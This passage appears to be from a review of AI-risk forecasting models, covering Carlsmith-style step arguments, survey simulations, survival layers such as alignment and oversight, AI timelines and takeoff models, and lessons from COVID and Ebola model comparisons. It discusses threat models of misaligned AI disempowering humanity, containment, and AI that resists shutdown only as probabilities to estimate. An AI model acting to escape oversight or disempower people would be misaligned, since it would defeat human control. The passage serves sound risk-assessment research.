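A health economist writing as Froolow tried to supply such ranges in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an essay for a 2022 competition run by the philanthropic Future Fund. Froolow surveyed 42 people interested in AI risk, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert. The probability questions assumed that someone would invent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. They followed Carlsmith's steps, but Froolow dropped the one on timelines and added one to exclude cases in which people deliberately tell an AI to do something catastrophic.

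The average answers multiply to an 18.7% risk of catastrophe from an out-of-control AI. Froolow then built 5,000 imaginary forecasters by drawing one survey answer at random for each step. This method comes from a paper by Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord on why humans have found no alien civilisations. Just over half of the imaginary forecasters put the risk below 3%, and around 5% put it at 50% or more. One very low answer makes the product small, and high answers at other steps cannot compensate, because a probability cannot exceed 100%.

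Froolow's headline figure of 1.6% is the geometric mean of the odds. A commenter who worked at the foundation behind the competition pointed out that the ordinary average was 9.65% and argued for acting on that figure. If a risk is equally likely to be 1% or 49%, the fair price for a bet on it is 25% of the payout, while the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Froolow replied that both averages conceal the distribution, which was the main point of the essay. The 9.65% is puzzling, because the average of independent draws should be close to the 18.7% product.

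Drawing each answer from a different person also separates answers that one person gave together. For Carlsmith's nine reviewers, multiplying each person's six answers and then averaging the results gives 11.2%, but averaging the answers for each step first and then multiplying gives 5.6%. Reviewers who are worried about one step tend to be worried about others, and mixing their answers removes those consistently pessimistic combinations. Froolow acknowledged that the method works badly when steps are correlated.

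Froolow advised funders to spend much more on finding out whether we live in a high-risk or a low-risk world. In a high-risk world, governments might give up much of AI's economic benefit for safety. In a low-risk world, they might treat AI more like natural pandemics, relying mostly on trust and responding massively if something goes wrong. Because the answer would change what governments do, this is a good argument if research can tell the two worlds apart. But the simulated worlds are combinations of survey answers, so the method assumes that people's disagreements reflect facts that research could settle.

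The essay is less clear about which step to study. Froolow looked for the most informative one by comparing the answers that produced risks below 3% with those that produced risks above 35%. In one passage, Froolow concludes that the best step to ask about is containment, meaning whether people could stop a misaligned AI from disempowering humanity. In the summary and conclusion, however, Froolow says the best early way to distinguish the low-risk world from the high-risk one is the chance that alignment proves easy. These two steps also account for most of the spread among Carlsmith's reviewers.

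Froolow also advised moving resources away from asking when AI will arrive. The simulation can't support that advice because every step assumed AGI had already arrived, although the survey asked when people expected AGI.

The survey's experts were also more pessimistic about containment, giving a misaligned AI a 76% chance of disempowering humanity once it could do serious damage, compared with 57% for the full group. Froolow attributed almost all of the difference between the two groups' estimates of total risk to this step. On a logarithmic scale, though, it accounts for about 62% of the difference, and the step about deliberate misuse accounts for another 22%.

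### The Analytica model

The Modelling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) rebuilt Carlsmith's argument in Analytica, a program for making visual models of uncertain quantities. Users can enter their own six probabilities, select reviewers and compare the results. They can also give weight to more general considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions about technology. The team hoped a shared model would help opponents find the source of their disagreement. A model had done this in a dispute over disused oil platforms off Santa Barbara, where 20 of 22 organisations eventually supported the same plan.

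For each step, the team fitted a bell curve to the reviewers' log-odds. The distribution for timelines is spread almost evenly from 0 to 100%, while the one for the final step lies close to 100%. Multiplying the six distributions gives an overall spread of expert opinion, with half below a 1% risk and about a tenth above 15%.

For their main sensitivity result, the team started with Carlsmith's figures and gradually widened the distributions around all six. The median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75%, but the average hardly changed. They concluded that the fall in the median was no reason to think the world is safer. They also noted that more uncertainty would raise the median risk if survival, instead of catastrophe, required six things to happen.

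This doesn't show which step matters most, because the team widened the uncertainty on all six by the same amount. But equal widening still implies a ranking. A small change in the log-odds of a probability p changes its logarithm by 1 − p times as much, so each step's contribution to the variance is proportional to (1 − p)². With Carlsmith's figures, alignment difficulty and disempowerment contribute 36% each, timelines and high-impact failures 12% each, incentives 4%, and the final step 0.2%. The steps with the lowest probabilities again contribute the most, but only because the calculation assumes that Carlsmith is equally unsure about every step.

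Participants in a workshop on the model also found problems with the steps themselves. They thought it was odd to require $1 trillion of damage as a step, because an AI might gain power covertly or even legally without causing a disaster first. Several wanted to split alignment difficulty into two questions: how likely someone is to build a misaligned system, and how hard it is to build an aligned one. Two funders who both rank alignment difficulty first could therefore have different research in mind.

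### Merging the steps

One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* merged the last three steps, as Soares had done, because splitting them hadn't helped. The commenter also showed how extra steps can lower the final estimate. If a forecaster is too modest to give anything more than 99%, adding ten irrelevant steps will cut the estimate by about a tenth.

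Merging steps doesn't change the product of any reviewer's probabilities, but it changes how the steps rank. Carlsmith's last three steps combine into a 25% chance that misaligned AI leads to catastrophe, well below his 40% for alignment difficulty. The MTAIR team suggested merging the first two steps as well. The table shows how many of the nine reviewers have their lowest probability in each part of the argument.

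| Most doubtful part | Six steps | Last three merged | First two also merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines and incentives | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Alignment difficulty | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Failures, disempowerment and catastrophe | 4 | 6 | 5 |

Alignment difficulty ranks first for more reviewers than any other step in the six-step version, but only for Thorstad in the three-step version. A funder could make the reviewers appear to agree that the most important question is what happens after someone deploys a misaligned system, just by combining all the later steps into one.

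Froolow also tested a shorter, four-step version of the argument. The geometric mean was largely unchanged, although fewer of the simulated worlds had a very low risk. So a model's ranking of uncertainties may change with its structure even when its total barely does.

### Many routes to catastrophe

Soares objected to the number of steps, but he also thinks catastrophe could happen in many ways, so survival requires several things to go right. His three probabilities were 85% for timelines, 95% for a version of alignment difficulty, and 95% for catastrophe if both hold.

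For Soares, the timelines step matters most. Settling it would have 50% of the maximum value, compared with 14% for each of the other steps. This result depends on the 2070 deadline. If nobody could build APS systems until 2080, the catastrophe he expects might only be delayed. Without a deadline, timelines would matter much less for his total risk, although the extra time could still be useful.

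His comments also point to uncertainty about how competently people would respond. He expected so much incompetence that people could fail even if alignment were not very hard. Suppose survival requires both a solution to alignment and a competent response, and the chance of a competent response is only 10%. Raising the chance of a solution from 30% to 60% would then reduce the risk only from 97% to 94%. Someone with this view could agree with Carlsmith that alignment is difficult but still prefer to investigate whether institutions would use a solution.

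The MTAIR team thought people should be uncertain whether to treat survival or catastrophe as the outcome with a list of requirements. Listing requirements for survival can leave out the possibility that people avoid disaster without following any particular plan, while listing requirements for catastrophe can leave out other ways it could happen.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the ways humanity might survive. They count near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices as failures to survive, and consider the next few thousand years. Their model has four layers of safety:

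- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Alignment: AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people can reliably detect and disable systems that do have destructive goals.

Catastrophe requires all four layers to fail, so the risk is the product of four probabilities of failure, each assuming that the earlier layers have failed. Cappelen and colleagues work through the estimates of several imaginary people. The table gives each layer's chance of success.

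| Imaginary person | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 66% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 22% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 48% |

Each person would learn the most from finding out whether the layer they consider most promising will work. That layer is alignment for the alignment fan and a ban for the cultural plateau fan. Their risk estimates differ only about twofold, but they would investigate different things first. The strong optimist's and the pessimist's estimates differ 6,561-fold, yet neither person has any reason to rank one layer above another.

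A ban is not a separate step in Carlsmith's list, so someone using only that list might never consider funding research on a ban. The longer period also changes the question about timelines, because Carlsmith's first step fails if APS systems arrive after 2070, whereas a technical plateau has to last for thousands of years.

Cappelen and colleagues also argue that the layers call for different actions, some of which conflict. They imagine safety technology that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to ban further research, and in 2040 a stronger system destroys humanity. If a ban is the best hope, safety work that prevents small accidents may therefore do hidden harm by making a ban less likely. Whether accidents lead to lasting bans could have a high decision value, because the answer might change what safety researchers should do. Five of Carlsmith's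 reviewers raised a similar question about warning shots, so people who prefer different models could plausibly share this research priority.

### Dependence between the layers

*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025), a commentary on the survival-stories argument, starts with the moderate optimist's 50% for every layer. People would probably use AI to oversee powerful AI, which works only if the overseeing AI is aligned. If half of oversight's 50% comes from such methods, its chance of success once alignment has failed is 25%, and the risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%. If oversight can also work through a ban, and the three kinds of method are equally likely, the chance falls to 16.7% and the risk rises to 10.4%.

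This also breaks the four-way tie and puts oversight last, because someone who already assumes that alignment and a ban have failed expects oversight to fail too. A funder should be careful with that result. Because the other methods would fail together, research on oversight that doesn't rely on aligned AI could be especially useful.

Attempting a ban could also weaken the later layers. Grossi describes a ban that cuts funding for AI research but fails to stop a powerful system from emerging, mostly through self-improvement. People would then understand the system less well and have outdated tools for controlling it. The decision to attempt a ban therefore depends on how much a failed attempt would damage oversight, as well as on the chance of success.

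The list of layers may also be incomplete. If an extra layer for unknown survival stories has a 50% chance of success, the moderate optimist's risk halves to 3.1%. If that layer contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk is 0.39%. The unknown stories together would then have a 94% chance of saving humanity, making them the leading uncertainty in the model. Grossi argues there is no sensible basis for giving them a number or even a range, so a funder can't calculate what looking for them would be worth.

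### An analysis without a ranking

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, examine several routes to catastrophe: misaligned AI acting autonomously, harmful use by people, failures within organisations, and competition that pushes developers to deploy unsafe systems. They decline to say which assumptions matter most to the total risk, because their framework has no calibrated numbers and an assumption's importance varies by route. They recommend comparing the routes behind two risk estimates before comparing the estimates.

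Their framework does bring in the chance of recovery, which Carlsmith includes only within the idea of permanent disempowerment. They divide existential risk into two parts:

Existential risk = P(catastrophe) × (1 − Q) + P(existential outcome without such a catastrophe)

Here a catastrophe is a civilisation-scale disaster involving AI, and Q is the chance that, if one happens, humanity avoids extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. The second part covers cases such as a gradual loss of human control without a catastrophe.

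Sienicki and Sienicki warn against judging safety by Q alone. If there is an 8% chance of a recoverable catastrophe and a 2% chance of an unrecoverable one, Q is 80%. A safety measure that cuts these chances to 4% and 1.5% reduces the existential risk from catastrophes by a quarter, but it also lowers Q to 73%.

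## Models of when powerful AI arrives and how fast it improves

Carlsmith's first step covers only whether people will be able to build dangerous AI by 2070. Several research groups have modelled when people will be able to do this and what would follow. Their models use equations, so anyone can rank the uncertainties by varying the inputs and comparing the results, instead of relying on a survey.

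Forecasters usually separate timelines, the dates when AI reaches important levels of ability, from takeoff, the speed at which it improves afterwards. The models broadly agree that timelines depend most on how capable AI must be before it can do AI research unaided, and that takeoff depends most on whether AI gets better at research faster than research gets harder. But they measure these factors in different units, and a modeller's choice of curve sometimes changes the forecast more than most of the inputs do.

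### How the models work

Most of the models track effective compute, the computing power used to train the best AI multiplied by the efficiency of the software.

Tom Davidson built an influential early model for Open Philanthropy, described in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023). One main input is the effective compute needed to train an AI that can do every mental task, which Davidson based partly on comparisons with the human brain. Another is the gap between that amount and the smaller amount needed to automate 20% of tasks. As AI crosses the gap, it takes over more of the work of improving chips and software, which brings the remaining tasks within reach sooner. Other inputs cover growth in investment, the returns to research, and bottlenecks from tasks that AI still can't do. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on takeoff speeds*, Davidson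 expected AI to take about three years to go from doing 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to doing all of them.

A wider gap makes takeoff slower because AI takes longer to cross it. If effective compute grows tenfold a year without accelerating, a thousandfold gap takes three years to cross and a millionfold gap takes six. The total requirement mainly affects the date. The research institute Epoch AI coded the model, ran 10,000 simulations with randomly drawn inputs, and analysed which parameters were most important, as described in its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds*.

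Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) uses a similar account of automation but adds a model of the whole economy. Investment pays for computing power, which trains more capable AI, and the extra output from automation pays for more investment. GATE's main inputs include the training requirement, the returns to research, and the costs of expanding investment quickly. GATE can therefore forecast economic growth, although the question about US growth by 2030 changed few forecasters' risk estimates in Rosenberg and colleagues' study. Epoch AI designed GATE for exploring many scenarios, and users can change the inputs on a website. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who reviewed GATE for Epoch AI, disagreed substantially with its modelling choices and emphasis, possibly because he held different empirical views.

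Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts at the point where AI has fully automated AI research. It asks how far better software alone could push progress while computing power stays fixed. The model has three main inputs:

- the initial speed-up in software progress from automation, between 2 and 32 times, with a median of 8
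- the returns to further software research
- the distance to the limits of software efficiency, between 6 and 16 factors of ten

If the returns exactly balance the growing difficulty of research, the initial speed-up persists. Ten years of software progress would then take five years at a speed-up of 2 and under four months at a speed-up of 32. With higher returns, progress keeps accelerating until it approaches the limits, and with lower returns it slows down. Davidson and Houlden ran simulations over the ranges of all three inputs, which gives a spread of outcomes but doesn't by itself rank the inputs by importance.

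The AI Futures Project's model covers both dates and speed. Its forecasters include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, two of Carlsmith's more pessimistic reviewers, and the group is best known for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI automates its own development within about two years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) has three stages:

1. AI becomes able to replace a leading company's entire coding staff. The group calls this an Automated Coder.
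2. AI matches the best human researchers at "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. AI can then do all AI research.
3. AI improves itself until it reaches superintelligence and eventually approaches the limits of intelligence.

The original version uses METR's measurements of time horizon to set the date of the first stage. A time horizon is the length of coding task, measured in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Other inputs include growth in computing power, the computing power available for experiments, and how quickly research taste improves.

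In the project's sensitivity analysis, the arrival date of the Automated Coder depends strongly on whether successive doublings of the time horizon get easier, on the current doubling time, and on the time horizon required. The time from the Automated Coder to superintelligence depends most on how much research taste improves with each increase in effective compute.

The group expresses that last uncertainty as the time AI takes to double its contribution to the speed of research. With the group's median inputs, research taste alone would make each doubling take 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% each takes at most about 70% as long as the one before. If the first doubling took six months, ten doublings would take about 13 years in the median case, but about 19 months if each took 70% as long as the one before. In the full model, growth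 in computing power shortens the 13-year case.

### An eight-input version

Thomas Kwa at METR thought the AI Futures Model's 33 inputs made it hard to understand, so he built a version with eight. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) leaves out time horizons and research taste. In this model, if S is software efficiency, then:

Growth rate of S = research effort / S^β

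The exponent β determines how quickly research gets harder. Kwa's range for β is 0.3 to 1. After a hundredfold improvement in software, the same research effort would produce growth a quarter as fast if β is 0.3 and a hundredth as fast if β is 1.

The share of research that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute rises. Kwa assumed that going from 50% to 73% automation would take between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute.

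Kwa varied each input while drawing the others at random. The exponent β and the steepness of the automation curve had the largest effects on the date when AI automates 99% of AI research. Setting β to 0.9 moved the median date from 2032 to 2034. A slow automation curve moved it into 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation required more than a 37-fold increase in effective compute.

Other inputs had modest effects, including the importance of labour relative to computing power, even though it seems crucial to an argument about bottlenecks. The model assumes that labour and computing power both grow rapidly, so progress continues whichever matters more. A modeller who expected computing power to stop growing could get a different ranking from the same equations.

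### Matching the inputs

The table matches the main inputs. A dash means that a model leaves out an input or gives it a minor role.

| Uncertainty | Davidson and GATE | Forethought | AI Futures | METR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability needed to automate research | Effective compute for full automation, and the gap from 20% | – | Level at which AI replaces all coders | Effective compute for half of tasks, and steepness of the curve |
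| Returns to research effort | Returns to software and hardware research | Returns to software research | How quickly ideas get harder to find | Exponent β |
| Limits set by computing power | Depend on investment | Held fixed | Shortage of computing power for experiments | Fixed growth path |
| Skill at choosing experiments | – | – | Research taste | – |
| Distance to the limits of efficiency | – | 6–16 factors of ten | – | – |
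| Feedback from the wider economy | Investment, and in GATE also economic growth | – | – | – |

Only the returns to research effort and the limits set by computing power appear in every column. Research taste has no separate counterpart in the other models, and only GATE models the economy in detail. Forethought's initial speed-up is missing from the table because the models that simulate automation calculate it instead of taking it as an input. A rank correlation like those for the crux questions therefore requires first deciding which inputs count as the same.

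Some inputs can be converted between models, though. On Kwa's curve, going from 20% to 99% automation would take between about 8,000 and 80 billion times as much effective compute. Davidson calls a similar quantity the gap, although Kwa's figures cover only AI research and stop short of 100%. If effective compute grew tenfold a year without any acceleration, this increase would take between four and 11 years. The steepness of Kwa's curve and the width of Davidson's gap therefore describe much the same uncertainty, which ranks high in both models.

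The models also have similar leading uncertainties about speed. Forethought's is whether returns to software research are high enough for progress to accelerate, and the AI Futures Project's is whether research taste improves quickly enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Both determine whether a feedback loop gets stronger or weaker, but they require different studies. A researcher could estimate returns to software research from past gains in software efficiency, but would have to test how well AI systems choose experiments to measure their research taste.

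The five models that agree are not fully independent. Davidson worked on two of them, GATE follows Davidson's approach to automation, and Kwa based the METR version on the AI Futures Model. The models could easily have the same omissions.

### When the curve matters more than the inputs

Ranking a model's inputs can miss the largest uncertainty if that uncertainty concerns the form of the model. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the computational physicist titotal (2025), makes this kind of objection to the forecasts behind *AI 2027*. Much of the critique concerns the assumption that time horizons might grow "superexponentially", with each doubling taking less time than the last. *The practical value of flawed models*, a response that defends publishing imperfect forecasts, agrees that the superexponential curve lacked justification.

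The effect is easiest to see with round numbers. Suppose the first doubling of the time horizon takes four months.

| Change in the length of each doubling | 10 doublings | 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer each time | 5.3 years | 19 years |
| No change | 3.3 years | 6.7 years |
| 10% shorter each time | 2.2 years | 2.9 years |

In the last row, the time horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so a modeller could require an AI that handles tasks lasting a year or a million years and still get a date before then. The required horizon is an important input under ordinary exponential growth but matters much less under the accelerating curve, so the choice of curve changes the ranking of uncertainties as well as the date.

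The curve also had a large effect on the real forecasts. With median inputs, the *AI 2027* model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027 on the accelerating curve and September 2028 on the exponential one. In the AI Futures Model, Kwa found that changing the input that controls the curve could move the Automated Coder's arrival from 2028 to 2049. With Kokotajlo's own inputs, exponential growth delayed the date by about five years, to 2034.

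The AI Futures Project also explained why its median-input forecast for a superhuman coder was about five years later in the new model than in the old one. Updated estimates of the inputs added about one year, and slower projected growth in computing power and staff added another. About two years came from lowering the estimate of how much AI speeds up its own development, partly to account for diminishing returns and partly to fix a programming error in the old model. Including the computing power needed for experiments added the last year. Changes to the model's form and code therefore mattered more than changes to its inputs. Kokotajlo similarly wrote that, for takeoff, disputes about how to model it mattered more than evidence about parameter values.

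Ordinary inputs can still shift a forecast by years. When Kokotajlo used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, even the exponential curve gave 2030 instead of 2034. Davidson's model originally predicted AGI in 2040, but the same equations with updated data on computing power and software give medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s, about a decade earlier.

The AI Futures Project noted in its August 2026 revision that disagreement about the time-horizon curve could lead to "vastly different predictions", so it looked for better measures to extrapolate. It added forecasts based on AI company revenue and on coding uplift, meaning how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies.

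A simple version of the uplift forecast has three inputs. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20, and five months for each doubling of the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. This excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Varying one input at a time gives the following results:

| Inputs | Months until an Automated Coder |
|---|---|
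| Kokotajlo's medians | 21 |
| Current uplift of 1.04 | 44 |
| Current uplift of 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 |

The low figure for current uplift comes from a METR study that METR thought was biased downwards, and the high one comes from a survey of Anthropic's staff, who may have overestimated it. The required uplift matters little. Under the earlier method, Kokotajlo had been unsure whether an Automated Coder needed a time horizon of a month or a century, a difference of about ten doublings. Changing the method therefore moved most of the uncertainty from an unclear threshold to current uplift, which researchers can measure today.

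Better measurements of uplift would also help METR's simpler model. Kwa listed controlled trials of uplift and repeated studies over time as ways to estimate the model's inputs. People using either model could support this research, even though Kwa's median was 2032 and Kokotajlo's had moved to mid-2028 by the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

The three August methods gave similar dates, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident, though they acknowledged that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their existing views. Less than three months later, new evidence led all the forecasters to change their forecasts substantially.

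### What researchers dispute after the November evidence

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provided that evidence. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at roughly twice the earlier pace and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

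The estimate is quite uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if METR includes models from other companies. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the conclusions.

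Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts had put the chance of that much acceleration by November below 4%. They now expect AI that can fully replace human AI researchers in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. In August, Kokotajlo, then the most bullish of them, had given such AI a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top human experts at virtually all mental tasks before 2028.

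The group's methods still give dates for fully automated research that are more than a year apart, although the unexpected measurement moved all of the forecasts. When Lifland and colleagues kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold acceleration, the AI Futures Model put the median date in February 2027. Extending the recent trend in research taste gave July or September 2027, and extending workers' own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028.

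Much of the argument since then concerns what caused the acceleration. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the reason. Anthropic may have made the same shift to large-scale training on reasoning a year later. If so, the acceleration could be a one-time event, and it would be weak evidence about whether AI's help with research will keep increasing. A second acceleration at OpenAI would be harder to explain this way.

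In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) suspects that computing power for experiments contributed to faster AI progress. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training was not the main explanation, but a company can also run more experiments without training larger models. If Tadepalli is right, AI would deserve less of the credit, and progress might depend more on the supply of chips.

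*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson now thinks the link from better AI to more labour is much stronger than expected, which brings full automation closer. The evidence changed his view of the link from labour to total effort only slightly, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still become a bottleneck later. So he updated strongly towards earlier dates but only moderately towards an intelligence explosion. Davidson argues that someone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration should still revise the model, because the same research effort must then be producing more progress than expected.

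Another dispute is whether success at measurable tasks will extend to harder ones. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) modifies the AI Futures Project's approach by separating two kinds of research judgement. One is whether a small experiment's result will hold at a larger scale, which AI can practise by checking the outcome. The other is whether a good score reflects something valuable, which is harder to check. If both improve as quickly as research taste does in the AI Futures Model, AI will outperform top experts at nearly everything in June 2027. If the judgement about value improves a sixth as fast, the date moves back 20 months to February 2029. The original model has no counterpart to this input.

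Data from inside the companies give some reason to take that input seriously. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated time horizons with those that OpenAI and Google report for their own work, at an 80% success rate. The extrapolations were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. If time horizons keep doubling every four months, correcting an error of that size would delay the forecast by only about 20 months. But Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would mean that real work is falling further behind the benchmarks.

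Tadepalli thinks the main disagreement about superintelligence concerns fields outside AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take a long time often argue that an AI could be superhuman at AI research and still lack the data to master other fields. METR's study provides no evidence against that view.

Some researchers have expected powerful AI to arrive much later than any of these models predict. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both helped run Epoch AI, discussed the case for AGI being three decades away.

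### From dates and speed to catastrophe

None of these models produces a probability of catastrophe, and an uncertainty that dominates a forecast of dates may have little effect on the risk. Carlsmith's first step requires only that dangerous AI become possible before 2070, so it holds whether that happens in 2028 or 2049. The input that controls the AI Futures Model's time-horizon curve could therefore move that model's forecast by two decades without changing Carlsmith's estimate much, unless the extra time made alignment or a competent response more likely.

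The arrival date could still matter a lot for decisions. Lifland and colleagues call for an urgent pause or slowdown because they think companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace all their researchers in 2027. If they are right, a government that needs several years to negotiate a pause or slowdown would have to start much sooner, even if its estimate of the risk by 2100 stayed the same.

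How much takeoff speed matters depends on what someone believes about the other steps. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 30% chance that less than a year would separate the Automated Coder from superintelligence. Suppose two people accept that figure. One puts the risk of catastrophe at 40% if takeoff is that fast and 10% otherwise, for a total of 19%. The other puts the risk at 0.1% at either speed, because they think killing everyone would be extremely hard for AI. Both could use the same takeoff model and agree that research taste is its leading uncertainty, but only the first would expect a study of research taste to change their estimate of the risk.

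## Epidemic models that disagree on size and agree on order

Epidemiologists have compared rankings across models more systematically than AI researchers have. Many teams model each serious outbreak, and their projections of its size can differ enormously. Officials still have to choose a policy, so several studies have checked whether the models rank policies in the same order. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), which came out of a workshop, applies the same idea to AI, treating agreement on the order of interventions as a positive signal even when models give very different estimates of the damage.

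The epidemic models usually agree much better on order than on size. But part of the agreement on order comes from which options the researchers chose to compare and how they adapted the models.

### Seventeen models of one county

*Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (Shea, Borchering and colleagues, 2023) describes an exercise that began in May 2020. The team invited modelling groups to project how COVID-19 would spread in a typical US county of about 100,000 people. The county had 180 reported cases and six deaths, and had to decide when to reopen nonessential workplaces. Sixteen groups supplied 17 models. Most models either moved the population between compartments, such as susceptible and infected, or simulated individual people. One was a neural network.

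Each group gave a full probability distribution for five outcomes under each of four options. The outcomes were infections, deaths, peak hospitalisations, the chance of a new outbreak and the number of days workplaces stayed closed. The table shows two of these outcomes, with all the models combined at equal weight.

| Option | Reduction in median infections | Days closed |
|---|---|---|
| Stay closed for six months | 82% | 184 |
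| Reopen when cases fall to 5% of their peak | 66% | 129 |
| Reopen two weeks after the peak | 46% | 96 |
| Reopen immediately | – | 0 |

The models gave widely different estimates of how many people would catch the virus if the county reopened immediately, but that option ranked worst for infections in every model. Shea and colleagues show each model's ranking in a colour-coded chart and call the rankings "generally consistent", but their article doesn't give a rank correlation. The rankings were less consistent for the chance of a new outbreak, where the options were sometimes nearly tied.

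The groups ran their models twice and discussed the anonymised results in between. In the first round they disagreed on how long workplaces would be closed if they never reopened during the period, because some counted from the start of the forecast and others from the first stay-at-home order or the declaration of a state of emergency. In the second round they all gave 184 days. Forecasters of AI risk may also disagree because they interpret a question differently. For example, two people asked about an AI that resists shutdown may picture different events.

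Shea and colleagues had not expected such consistent rankings, because nobody knew in 2020 how well the restrictions would work. The agreement is less surprising given that the options run from strictest to loosest. Almost any model in which people infect each other at work will produce fewer infections the longer workplaces stay closed. The order also depends on the goal. Ranking the four options by fewest days closed exactly reverses it, so two officials could accept all 17 models and still want opposite policies.

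The researchers also looked for an assumption that would change which option was best, which they said would have been a top priority for research. They found no obvious one. Because the models agreed so closely on what to do, comparing them gave no guidance on which uncertainties to study.

### Thirty-seven models of Ebola

A harder test compares interventions that work in different ways. Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017), in *Essential information*, collected 37 published compartmental models of Ebola, most of them prompted by the 2014 outbreak in West Africa. They recoded every model to start with ten infectious people in a population of 10,000. Without intervention, projected cases ranged from 184 to 9,887, a 54-fold difference.

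They then simulated five interventions in each model, assuming that each one changed the relevant quantity by 30%.

| Intervention | Models in which it was best |
|---|---|
| Reducing transmission at funerals | 22 |
| Reducing transmission in the community | 10 |
| Reducing the share of patients who die | 3 |
| Reducing transmission in hospitals | 2 |
| Admitting more patients to hospital | 0 |

Funeral transmission was among the top two in 29 models and community transmission in 33. Li and colleagues concluded that the models ranked the options fairly consistently although they differed on size.

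Some of this consistency comes from the method. Seventeen of the models had no separate compartments for hospitals or funerals, so the researchers had to represent each intervention in them as a cut in overall transmission. They calculated the size of each cut from the average parameters of the eight models that had both compartments. Because the cuts were the same in all 17 models, those models had to rank the interventions in the same order, apart from random variation between simulations.

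Of the 37 models, 22 ranked funeral transmission first. These were the 17 simplest models, four of the five with a hospital compartment but no funeral compartment, and only one of the 15 that represented funerals explicitly. In six of the eight full models, reducing community transmission was best. Some agreement remains without the 17 simplest models, since 12 of the other 20 put funerals in the top two and at least 16 put community transmission there. But those 17 models all rest on one set of averages, so their rankings don't give a funder 17 independent reasons to support safer burials.

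The ranking also depends on how well each intervention works. If a campaign could halve community transmission while the other interventions stayed at 30%, it would be the best option in 32 of the 37 models.

### What was worth finding out about Ebola

Li and colleagues also calculated the decision value of learning which model was right, giving all 37 equal weight. With fewer cases as the goal, the formula is:

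Decision value = lowest average caseload − average of each model's lowest caseload

The first term applies if officials must choose one intervention for all the models, and the second if they can choose after learning which model is right.

Suppose one model projects 200 cases with safer burials and 300 with less community contact, while another projects 8,000 and 9,000. Safer burials lead to fewer cases in both, so finding out which model is right has no decision value, even though their projections for safer burials differ 40-fold. If the second model's figures were swapped and the models were equally likely to be right, the best single choice would be less community contact, with an average of 4,150 cases. Finding out which model is right before choosing would lower the average to 4,100, so the information would be worth 50 cases.

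Knowing which of the 37 real models was right would cut expected cases by 11%, or about 3,300 cases in an outbreak the size of West Africa's, which had 28,646. Li and colleagues calculated that officials would get 82% of that benefit from learning only which compartments the right model had. They would get 12% from learning only whether its projected caseload was low, high or in between, although the size of the outbreak had dominated public debate about the models.

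This is the clearest evidence from epidemics that the uncertainty people argue about most can matter little for a decision. The 82% figure calls for some caution because it too may partly reflect how the researchers added interventions to models not designed to include them, as they acknowledge.

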